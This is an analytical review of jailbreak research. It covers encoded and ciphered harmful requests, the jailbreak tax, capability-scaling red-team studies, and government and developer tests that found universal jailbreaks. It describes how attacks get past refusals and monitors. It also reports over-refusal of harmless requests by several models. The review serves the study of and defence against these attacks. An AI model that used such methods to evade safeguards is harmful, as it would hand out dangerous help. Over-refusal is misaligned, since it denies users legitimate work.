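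| Encoded text | 0.13% | 65.60% |

The models give harmful help fairly often while they can read the request, but almost never once they often fail to read it. Their replies suggest that these reading failures cause the drop. Mistral 7B read one request about breaking into accounts as an instruction to download an image 573 pixels square, and Gemma 3 4B answered a request about making chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party.

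Failure to understand the requests doesn't explain every change, though. In one of the readable forms, Gemma 2 9B's rate of harmful help fell from 12% to 0.33% with no comprehension failures, so it must have been refusing requests it had previously answered. Mistral 7B's rate rose in the same form, from 91% to 98.67%. The altered forms also changed the wording around the requests, so Maddula can't attribute either shift to a particular alteration.

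The study gives good evidence that a low $d$ can hide poor refusal, but it doesn't measure $r$ under encoding. Dividing the safe responses by the total of safe and harmful ones gives 77% in plain text and 99.6% in encoded text, as if encoding had made the models much better at refusing. Part of the increase occurs because Mistral 7B, which refused least, misunderstood nearly 97% of the encoded requests and so mostly dropped out of the calculation. The rest may come from curt refusals that the models gave without understanding the request.

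The labels are less certain for the altered text than overall. A human annotator agreed with the automated label on 93 of 100 replies drawn at random, but confirmed only 19 of 29 comprehension failures in the three forms that models misread most. Of the other ten, six were safe responses, two were harmful help and two were too unclear to classify. If the same share of all 2,048 comprehension failures in those forms were harmful help, the study would have missed about 140 harmful answers, nearly double the 74 it counted there. Two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that the tiny rates in the table could be too low.

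The set-up has other limits. Maddula sampled each reply once, used only English, and ran compressed versions of the models, which may read altered text less well. Three models were also told to keep their replies short, which makes comparisons between models less reliable. The study included no harmless requests for comparison, so it can't separate general trouble with reading from a response to harmful content.

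A fault in testing can make a model look safe. Maddula left a sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, out of the main results because it returned nothing for the 300 encoded requests. A test that counted only harmful answers would have given it a perfect safety score. A limit on output length apparently caused the empty responses, since 46 prompts from the affected part of the run all produced text when Maddula removed it.

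Zhang and colleagues included harmless requests, which Maddula's study lacks, and also tested whether the encoding itself affected the models' responses. They put readable requests inside the wording that normally accompanies encoded ones. This wording alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%, so most of that model's apparent caution was a reaction to the wording. Qwen2.5 7B hardly reacted to the wording, and only the encoding made it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

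*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that take in more than text, tests understanding directly and scores it separately from refusal. It calls refusing without understanding "reflexive refusal", and failing to do either a "comprehension gap". Both closed models in the test understood most of the harmful requests, while no open model understood more than about half. One model, Muse Spark, often refused harmful requests without understanding why they were harmful.

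*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) found a similar problem in models that reason about several images. Models that understood the prompt better also had a higher attack success rate. That comparison used only two pairs of models, and the models in each pair may differ in other ways.

A measured $d$ depends on what the tester accepts as understanding. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested understanding by asking models to summarise the harmful goal of each request in English. For smaller models working in less widely used languages, harmful answers fell by about ten points on requests they failed to summarise correctly and stayed roughly level on the others. But the models still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests they failed to summarise, presumably because they had understood enough to answer.

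### How useful the answers are

Getting past a refusal doesn't guarantee a good answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a striking published result against GPT-4 and found that the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has a language model judge whether each reply is a refusal and rate how specific and convincing it is. The score is

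$$(1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. This is close to $(1-r)q$. A model that misreads the request and answers something else should also score badly, so the score takes in some of $d$ as well.

The rating method makes a large difference to measured success. On 1,361 replies that people had also rated, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01.

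Souly and colleagues then tested whether the jailbreaks themselves made answers worse. They tried 37 jailbreaks on a model without refusal training, and separately on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. Refusals should have little effect on either test, so a lower score would mostly reflect lost ability. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower performance the most.

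A convincing answer can still be wrong, and few people can safely check whether harmful instructions work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past those refusals and marked the answers. Their jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that a model loses:

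$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The accuracy under the jailbreak counts only questions that the model answered, so the tax isolates the loss in $q$. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear relation to how often a jailbreak succeeded. It wasn't consistently higher for harder mathematics. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, it was no lower for the larger models.

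Even a large jailbreak tax may not protect a model if the jailbreak also removes most of its refusals. If a jailbreak cuts the strong model's $r$ from 0.97 to 0.3 and halves $q$, the model's exposure still rises almost twelvefold. The tax would have to reach about 96% to cancel that increase, which is higher than the largest tax Nikolić and colleagues measured.

The most direct evidence on newer models comes from Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five biology benchmarks of harmless questions. For each jailbreak, they kept the best result from ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, compared with 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting.

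These losses aren't quite the same as the 2025 tax, because Zhu and colleagues marked every question, including any that the model couldn't decode. Their figures therefore combine $d$ and $q$. Most of their jailbreaks used encoding, and in the transcripts they audited, success at decoding correlated strongly with success at the task (0.79), so much of Haiku's loss probably came from failing to read the questions.

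That may be one reason the two studies disagree about stronger models. A model that reads better can recover nearly everything from an encoded question, but that skill helps less when a jailbreak does its damage in some other way. The models and jailbreaks also differed, so the disagreement may have other causes.

A model that can decode a question may still answer it badly. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which found that models reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they could translate accurately. Zhu and colleagues likewise saw larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning. The overall average for Opus 4.6 also combines uneven results. It lost about 3.5% on average across four of the benchmarks, but on the fifth its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%.

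An attacker cares more about how good an answer is than about how much the jailbreak degraded it. Under the jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting had higher average scores on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 had without a jailbreak. A stronger model can therefore lose noticeable performance to a jailbreak and still be more useful to an attacker than a weaker model at its best.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on this loss of quality when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right for single questions, although the study covers only one developer's models and most of its jailbreaks don't get past the company's current filters. Longer tasks may be different. In a preliminary test on multi-step biology research tasks, nine jailbreaks cut the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by 40% on average. The agents also often slipped back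 into plain text, where a monitor could have caught them, but a more skilled attacker might lose less performance.

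## Evidence that stronger models are more exposed to encoded requests

A model that decodes more requests without refusing more of them will give more harmful answers. Several teams have looked for this effect by sending the same encoded requests to weaker and stronger models. Their data suggest that a model becomes exposed to an encoding when it first learns to read it, but that its exposure doesn't reliably keep growing as it gets stronger. Most of the teams drew the broader conclusion that stronger models were more exposed.

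### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The first comparisons date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on encoded requests in English and Chinese, covering 11 areas, including crime and insults. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was unsafe. With the most effective English encoding, an average of 23.7% of all GPT-3.5 replies and 72.1% of all GPT-4 replies were rated unsafe. The averages for the most effective Chinese encoding were 17.4% and 45.2%. Yuan and colleagues attributed the difference to GPT-4's better understanding of instructions, and saw it as a warning about larger and more powerful models.

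People also read 50 replies per encoding, all from the crime area, and marked whether each was natural and relevant to the request. Plain-text refusals counted as relevant, so the relevant share is a rough measure of how often a model could read the request. The table covers the three encodings that GPT-3.5 could read reasonably often. Its last column is the unsafe share divided by the relevant share.

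| Encoding | Model | Relevant replies | Unsafe replies | Unsafe ÷ relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-3.5 | 48% | 37.2% | 78% |
| English | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.3% | 68% |
| Chinese, first | GPT-3.5 | 52% | 39.2% | 75% |
| Chinese, first | GPT-4 | 98% | 46.2% | 47% |
| Chinese, second | GPT-3.5 | 72% | 26.6% | 37% |
| Chinese, second | GPT-4 | 98% | 10.7% | 11% |

GPT-3.5 no longer looks safer than GPT-4 when the comparison accounts for the requests it failed to understand. With the second Chinese encoding, GPT-3.5 gave more unsafe replies than GPT-4 even without this adjustment. The adjustment is crude, since the relevance figures come from small samples and the gap in English could easily be chance. Still, much of GPT-4's apparent disadvantage seems to come from understanding more of the requests.

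Decoding skill can't explain one of the results. In another condition, Yuan and colleagues left the requests in ordinary language and changed only the instructions around them. Both models understood nearly everything, yet GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 70.9% of the time in English and GPT-3.5 only 38.2%. GPT-4 may have followed the surrounding instructions more faithfully. Those instructions also mattered in the encoded conditions, where a different version cut GPT-4's unsafe replies in the English encoding from 68.3% to 2.0%, so the headline rates reflect both the encoding and the instructions.

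Yuan and colleagues also tested several other models, including Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave relevant replies to 96% of crime requests in the same English encoding. None of its replies were unsafe. So two models from the same year read the encoding about equally well, but only one gave harmful help, and it did so in most cases.

Wei and colleagues tested the same two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 2023, with people labelling the replies. On one common encoding, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 3% of requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't follow the request. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% and refused the rest. They concluded that some vulnerabilities emerge only at sufficient scale, which fits that result. But several role-play attacks in ordinary language worked better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4. The stronger model changed which attacks worked,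 but an attacker who tried all of them would have succeeded on 100% of requests with either model.

### Encodings that only newer models could read

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues found that encodings they had invented didn't work even on GPT-4, apparently because nothing like them appeared in its training data, but invented encodings did work on later models. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four models on 50 harmful requests, using both familiar and invented encodings. They recorded both how often each model fully decoded the request and how often it gave a harmful answer, which makes their study more informative than most. The table compares an encoding that all four models could usually read with a harder one that only GPT-4o could.

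| Model | Easier encoding: decoded | Easier encoding: harmful | Harder encoding: decoded | Harder encoding: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 40% | 92% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92% | 66% | 2% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 54% | 8% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 88% | 0% | 46% |

Handa and colleagues argue that more sophisticated models are more likely to be jailbroken with complex encodings. They point to the harder encoding, which only GPT-4o could reliably decode and where it gave the most harmful answers.

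The easier encoding gave the opposite result. GPT-4o decoded it best and gave the fewest harmful answers, while Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, gave more than twice as many. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this, observing that when two models decode about equally well, the bigger one tends to be safer. An attacker who could pick the most effective encoding for each model would have succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 78% on GPT-4o, 66% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 54% on Llama 3.1 70B. These rates don't consistently rise or fall with model strength.

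GPT-4o decoded slightly fewer requests in the harder encoding than in the easier one, but gave nearly twice as many harmful answers. Better reading can't explain that rise, so the model must have refused a smaller share of the requests it decoded. Mismatched generalization would predict this for an encoding far from anything in the model's refusal training.

The figures for the two Llama models are harder to believe. Llama 3.1 8B fully decoded none of the requests in the harder encoding, yet the judge marked 46% of its replies as harmful. Handa and colleagues think models can work out the meaning from a partly decoded request, which is plausible. The judge, a small language model (GPT-4o mini), may instead have accepted vague replies that merely sounded harmful. Either way, the "decoded" column doesn't reliably measure whether a model understood the request.

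### The same family at two sizes

Comparisons between developers mix differences in ability with differences in safety training. Comparing models within one family reduces that problem. The most dramatic such comparison is in *Assessing Vulnerabilities in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models Through Hex Injection* (Gu and Liu, 2025), a two-page student abstract presented at the AAAI conference. Gu and Liu tested Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and one of Google's Gemma models, and reviewed the replies by hand.

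| Model | Harmful answers, plain text | Harmful answers, encoded | Prompts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 17% | 150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% | 200 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6% | 84% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 94% | 50 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74% | 86% | 50 |

The 70B models could usually decode the request and the 8B models often couldn't, although Gu and Liu had expected the smaller models to be more vulnerable. All four Llama models refused nearly everything in plain text, so their harmful answers to encoded requests were clearly due to the encoding. The Gemma figure is weak evidence about the effect of encoding, because that model already gave harmful answers to 74% of the plain-text prompts.

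The jump from 0% to 94% is far too large to be chance, even with only 50 prompts for the larger model. But the study tested only two sizes of Llama, too few to tell a sudden step from a gradual rise. Gu and Liu also didn't measure decoding separately. They noticed that the larger models sometimes decoded a request wrongly and still carried out its instructions.

Handa and colleagues tested the same two Llama 3.1 models, and their results help interpret the jump. On one common encoding, the 70B model decoded 78% of requests and gave harmful answers to 44%, while the 8B model decoded none and gave harmful answers to 16%. Gu and Liu found a difference in the same direction. On the easier encoding in the earlier table, which both models could read, the larger model gave harmful answers to 54% of requests and the smaller model to 88%. Of these two encodings, the larger model was more exposed only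 on the one that the smaller model couldn't read.

A third encoding was an exception. Llama 3.1 8B fully decoded only 6% of the requests but gave harmful answers to 72%, while the 70B model decoded far more and gave harmful answers to 44%. The 8B model may have understood the gist, since this encoding leaves much of the text recognisable. A model's failure to decode a request exactly is therefore not dependable protection.

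More recent models also seem to need a certain level of capability to read a given encoding. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode four encodings that Haiku 4.5, a smaller model of the same generation, could not. When they ranked each model's losses across all their jailbreaks, the losses stayed low for most of the list and then rose sharply, with the rise coming later for more capable models. The questions were harmless, so these results show that stronger models can read and use more encodings, but they don't show that stronger models refuse harmful requests less often.

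*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) similarly found that recent models could follow unfamiliar encodings that earlier and smaller models could not, though with only five samples per model.

### The claim that exposure grows with capability

The most ambitious claim comes from Huang, Li and Tang (2025), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, a paper at the ICLR machine learning conference. They adjusted the difficulty of their encodings to suit each model, and concluded that "more capable models are more severely jailbroken". If that were generally true, it would support the view that misuse becomes harder to block as models get better at reading disguised requests.

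Huang and colleagues' main results, however, don't show a steady rise. They tested five models from 2024 on the 320 requests in the HarmBench test set, and counted a request as a success if any attempt at it drew a harmful answer. They also tried eleven older encodings and counted a success if any of them worked. The table lists each family's models from weakest to strongest.

| Model | Adjustable encodings | Attempts per request | Older encodings |
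|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 36 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 | 28.1% |

The strongest Claude model has the highest rate with the adjustable encodings, but the weakest has the second highest. GPT-4o has a lower rate than GPT-4o mini. Most of these gaps are small, and with 320 requests, a difference of four or five points between two models could easily be chance. Within a family, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Claude 3 Opus is reasonably clear.

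The largest gap is between developers. Attacks succeeded much less often against both OpenAI models than against any of the three Claude models, even though Huang and colleagues made nearly twice as many attempts on the OpenAI models. Extra attempts can only raise this kind of success rate, so giving every model 20 attempts would have widened the gap. GPT-4o was no weaker than Claude 3 Haiku, which suggests that differences in safety training, or in how well the encodings suited each model, mattered more than capability.

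Those encoding settings also differed between models. Claude 3 Haiku had one type of encoding, the two stronger Claude models had another, and the OpenAI models had an easier version of Haiku's. This was reasonable because a single setting would have been too hard for some models and too easy for others, and an attacker would adapt in the same way. But the resulting rates estimate how well an attack worked after some tuning, so they depend partly on how good the tuning was.

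With the older encodings, the rate falls by nearly half from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Sonnet but nearly doubles from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, so no single trend with capability fits both families. Huang and colleagues don't report how often each model decoded these requests, so it isn't clear why the families differ. GPT-4o mini may have misread some requests that GPT-4o could answer, while Anthropic may have trained its newer models to refuse encodings that were already well known.

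The claim that stronger models are more exposed to encoded requests comes mainly from a separate experiment in which Huang and colleagues tried encodings of many difficulties on 35 requests, with six attempts at each. For each encoding, they compared the attack success rate with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the questions were encoded the same way. In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, attacks reached a higher peak success rate on the stronger model, which also kept a higher MMLU score at that peak. Google's Gemini models showed no peak, because attacks on them kept improving as the encodings got easier.

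An advantage of this experiment is that every model gets the same number of attempts. But each request changes the rate by almost three percentage points, and choosing the best of many settings on such a small set tends to pick lucky results. The result also conflicts with the full test, where GPT-4o did not have the higher rate. The full test deserves more weight because it is nine times as large.

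Some of the evidence does support Huang and colleagues. They could afford their larger searches for good settings only on the cheaper models, so they may have underestimated how exposed the expensive ones are. On a second, smaller set of 50 requests, the two stronger Claude models reached 94% in six and nine attempts, while Haiku needed 21 to reach 92%. GPT-4o was still well below GPT-4o mini on that set, at 66% against 88%.

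"More severely" could also refer to the quality of the answers instead of their frequency. The claim is much stronger on that reading, and Zhu and colleagues' later results on Claude support it, but an attack success rate doesn't measure answer quality.

### A step that moves

Most of these results fit a threshold better than a steady rise in harmful answers as models improve. With a given encoding, the weakest models can't read it and so give almost no harmful answers. Once a model can read it reliably, better reading barely changes the rate of harmful answers, and any further change must come from how often the model refuses.

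OpenAI's models seem to have followed this pattern on one common encoding that both Wei and colleagues and Handa and colleagues tested. Depending on the set-up, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 0–3% of requests and GPT-4 to 9–34%. The later GPT-4o decoded every request and gave harmful answers to 10%. The two teams used different requests and judges, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but there is no sign that exposure kept rising after GPT-4.

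Wei and colleagues identified a second encoding that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow, and suggested that a future GPT-5 might manage it. When Handa and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it could already decode 98% of requests in that encoding. Its rate of harmful answers was 24%, compared with 16% for GPT-4 in the earlier study. A later model did learn to read the encoding, as Wei and colleagues suggested, but near-perfect reading brought at most a modest increase in harmful answers.

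Developers may have closed part of the gap by training models on encodings once they became well known. Handa and colleagues give this explanation for why GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 10% to 24% of requests in three familiar encodings that it decoded almost perfectly. The rate was 30% to 40% in less familiar encodings that it could usually decode. The refusals don't seem to have been indiscriminate. When Handa and colleagues rewrote the requests to be harmless but kept the alarming words, GPT-4o and Gemini wrongly treated at most 16% of them as unsafe in any encoding.

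Familiar encodings can therefore become safer while new ones become usable, so a stronger model may offer attackers more routes even if no single route works more often. This is probably the best reason to worry about capability. It means developers have more encodings to defend against, but a developer that does this well could still release a safer model than its last one.

Huang and colleagues propose a different mechanism, computational overload, in which translating a difficult encoding leaves a model less capacity to judge whether the request is harmful. They found that MMLU scores fell steadily as the encodings got harder, which fits this explanation, but they didn't show that overload caused the failures to refuse. If overload is the cause, any given encoding would take up less of a stronger model's capacity, leaving more for detecting harm. An attacker could respond with a harder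 encoding, but only up to the point where the model can no longer reply coherently. In their tests of smaller models, harmful answers first rose with difficulty and then fell to zero as the replies became incoherent.

Both mechanisms imply that a model is most exposed near the limit of what it can read, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is a gap in refusal training, adding refusal examples in more encodings should help. If it is overload, giving the model more time or computation to examine the request might help more.

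The studies can't separate these explanations, partly because safety training differs between their models in ways that nobody outside the companies can measure. It may differ even within a family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is stronger and newer than Claude 3 Opus, so a difference between them could reflect general ability, better safety training or a change in what Anthropic chose to have its models refuse. The studies also tested few models from each family. Huang and colleagues' full test included three Claude models and two from OpenAI, and Gu and Liu tested two sizes of Llama. Showing a steady trend would take many more models.

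Automated judges make errors that may differ between weak and strong models. A weak model's half-garbled reply can seem harmful when it isn't, while a strong model's encoded reply may be hard for the judge to read. Huang and colleagues found that a language-model judge alone produced many false positives, so they had people check every reply it marked as unsafe. This should make the successes they report more reliable than those in Handa and colleagues' study. But nobody checked the replies the judge marked as safe, so any harmful ones among them were not counted.

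*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of answers obtained as well as the share that were unsafe, because a missing answer isn't a successful refusal. Tests on encoded requests should also count irrelevant answers separately, as Maddula did.

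## Evidence that capability brings little or some protection

A weak model's inability to read encoded requests doesn't protect it from requests in ordinary language, which nearly all current models can read. For these requests, better reading adds little exposure and may help a stronger model notice what the user is really after. Researchers who attacked weaker and stronger models, mainly in ordinary language, got different results. One large study found that capability gave substantial protection, a government testing body found almost none, and two smaller studies had mixed results.

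### The gap between attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used language models to attack other language models, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open-weight models, with their refusal training removed so that they would not decline to write attacks. The 29 targets ranged from small open-weight models to leading closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each attacker used four methods modelled on human testing, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. All four methods use ordinary language, so the study did not test encoded requests.

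Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. For each target, the team recorded the highest success rate any attacker achieved. That rate declined gently as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, about 0.62, and fell sharply once the target's score was higher. The fitted curve accounted for 83% of the variation between targets ($R^2 = 0.83$), after the team excluded four early Llama models that were much harder to attack than expected from their scores.

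The team then predicted the success rate for each pair from the difference between the two models' scores. If $a$ is the attacker's score, $t$ the target's and $S$ the success rate, the formula is

$$\operatorname{logit}(S) = k\,[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)] + b, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the failure rate, counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The part in square brackets is the capability gap. $b$ sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable, and $k$ sets how quickly the rate changes as the gap grows. The formula's graph is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, with success nearly certain when the attacker is far more capable than the target and very rare when it is far less capable.

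To forecast how well human testers would do, Panfilov and colleagues gave a human a fixed score of 0.898 and used the median values across targets, $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. The formula then predicts the following.

| Target's score | Predicted success rate of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 82% |
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.98 | 2% |

So human testers should gradually succeed less often as models improve, and even an evenly matched human would succeed on fewer than a third of requests. The lower rows need some caution because scores near the top of an exam leave little room for further differences, and a few mistakes in the answer key could shift the prediction a lot.

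The forecast also assumes a fixed attacker, but real attackers can switch to stronger models. Against a target that scores 0.80, the formula gives an attacking model that scores 0.62 a success rate of about 9%, and one that scores 0.88 a rate of about 56%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in mid-2026 that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's summary of the work. If attackers' models improve as fast as their targets, the gap stays the same and the curve predicts no gain in safety.

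The four excluded models, Llama 2 in three sizes and Llama 3 8B, resisted even attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's training made it refuse even some harmless requests, and that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on attacks. Later Llama models lost this extra resistance and fit the general curve. Without the four exceptions, the curve fairly describes the other 25 targets, but the exceptions suggest that a developer's choices can outweigh a large difference in capability.

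Even for the other 25, the exam score may reflect safety training rather than capability. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they spend on safety training, so Panfilov and colleagues used general capability as a proxy for a target's defences. Newer models tend to have both higher scores and more safety training, and the study can't separate the two. The team also gave every target the same written safety instructions. A stronger model may follow such instructions more faithfully. That would be a real benefit of capability, but it would depend on someone supplying the instructions.

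An attacker's success was more closely related to its exam scores in the social sciences than to those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers rely on persuasion and psychological insight. If so, a more capable target might resist because it recognises manipulation. That skill would help much less against a new encoding. This is speculative, since a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion directly.

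Earlier work had pointed the same way. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that attacks resembling human ones succeeded less often on more capable models, which Panfilov and colleagues credit as the first measurement of the relationship. Panfilov and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence from Howe and colleagues that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family better resisted an automatically optimised attack. However, Howe and colleagues also studied training models on attacks and concluded that extra computing power helps the attacker more than the defender. Panfilov and colleagues count Huang and colleagues' work on adjustable encodings as partial support, although Huang and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion.

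### What government testers found

AISI has tested more than 30 leading systems since late 2023, and its results suggest that capability alone gives little protection. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The correlation was minimal, with an $R^2$ of 0.097, which means that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI did not find strong evidence for its hypothesis that more capable systems might be more resilient even without additional safeguards.

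AISI's testers also found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. These jailbreaks reliably produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But some safeguards took far longer to defeat than others. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in about 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

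That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but it comes from a single pair of unnamed systems, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. The time also depends on what the expert already knows. The 10-minute figure is low partly because someone else had already published the weakness. A novice would probably take much longer on either system.

The newer system may also have been more capable, so the comparison alone can't show why it took longer to jailbreak. AISI attributes this mainly to developers doing more safety training, monitoring conversations as they happen, and fixing known jailbreaks faster. Its other comparisons support this explanation. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. One model took much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for another kind of misuse.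 General capability can't easily explain a difference within one model, but a monitor built for a particular subject can.

AISI adds that a more capable system may even be easier to attack if its other defences don't keep up, for example if its monitor is weaker. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies discusses the same figures, also attributes the gains to engineering investment, and stresses that attackers improve alongside defenders.

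### The forecast and the models of 2026

The available results don't show that AISI's experts needed more time to jailbreak the stronger models of 2026, as they should have if human testers were steadily losing ground. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the experts' universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak drew prohibited content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

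AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its release in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

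These tests don't refute the forecast, because they measure something different. Panfilov and colleagues predict how often four existing methods will work, while AISI's experts can invent new ones. A person who finds a weakness can also reuse it on other requests, which Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their methods. For GPT-5.6, the testers also had help that a real attacker wouldn't get. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and watch the classifiers' verdicts in real time. The six-hour result in 2026 concerned cyber requests and the earlier seven-hour result concerned biology, so comparing them doesn't show that progress has stalled.

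Still, a fixed human score seems a poor way to represent expert attackers, because they can learn from each other and increasingly use AI. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

OpenAI's search for jailbreaks suggests that the protection in GPT-5.6 came largely from blocking. The company spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks, then ran the best universal jailbreak on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the full safeguards in place, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after further changes it succeeded on none.

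The model's capability gave almost no protection against this attack, and the surrounding system stopped most of it. OpenAI chose the attack because it worked unusually well, so the model alone probably resists most others better. The final figure of zero applies only to an attack that OpenAI already knew about.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, seems to give more support to the idea that capability protects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the previous family. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. Astra is also much more capable. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that Irregular, a security company, gave both models 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products. Astra solved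 86 and Sol 34.

Whether Astra is safer than Sol depends on both its refusals and its capability. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests, down from 41% for Sol, but it could solve about two and a half times as many challenges. Multiplying the two changes gives Astra roughly half of Sol's exposure. This estimate is rough, because it combines two unrelated tests and treats every solved challenge as equally useful to an attacker. Still, it suggests that a developer can improve refusal faster than usefulness to attackers grows, at least from one model to the next.

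OpenAI attributes the improvement to new safety training, including training on attacks. Its biology tests, which check the model's replies without the external monitors, make that explanation more plausible. The table gives scores from the two system cards, on a scale of 0 to 1. The first two columns show how often the model avoided an unsafe reply to requests at two levels of concern, and the last shows how often it did not refuse harmless requests.

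| Model | Severe requests | Dual-use requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

The safety scores did not rise with every new model, as they should have if capability alone drove them. They rose with GPT-5.4, but that model also wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless requests, so its caution was partly indiscriminate. The scores slipped slightly over the next two releases as OpenAI reduced those refusals. Astra then improved sharply on both safety measures while refusing only slightly more harmless requests than Sol.

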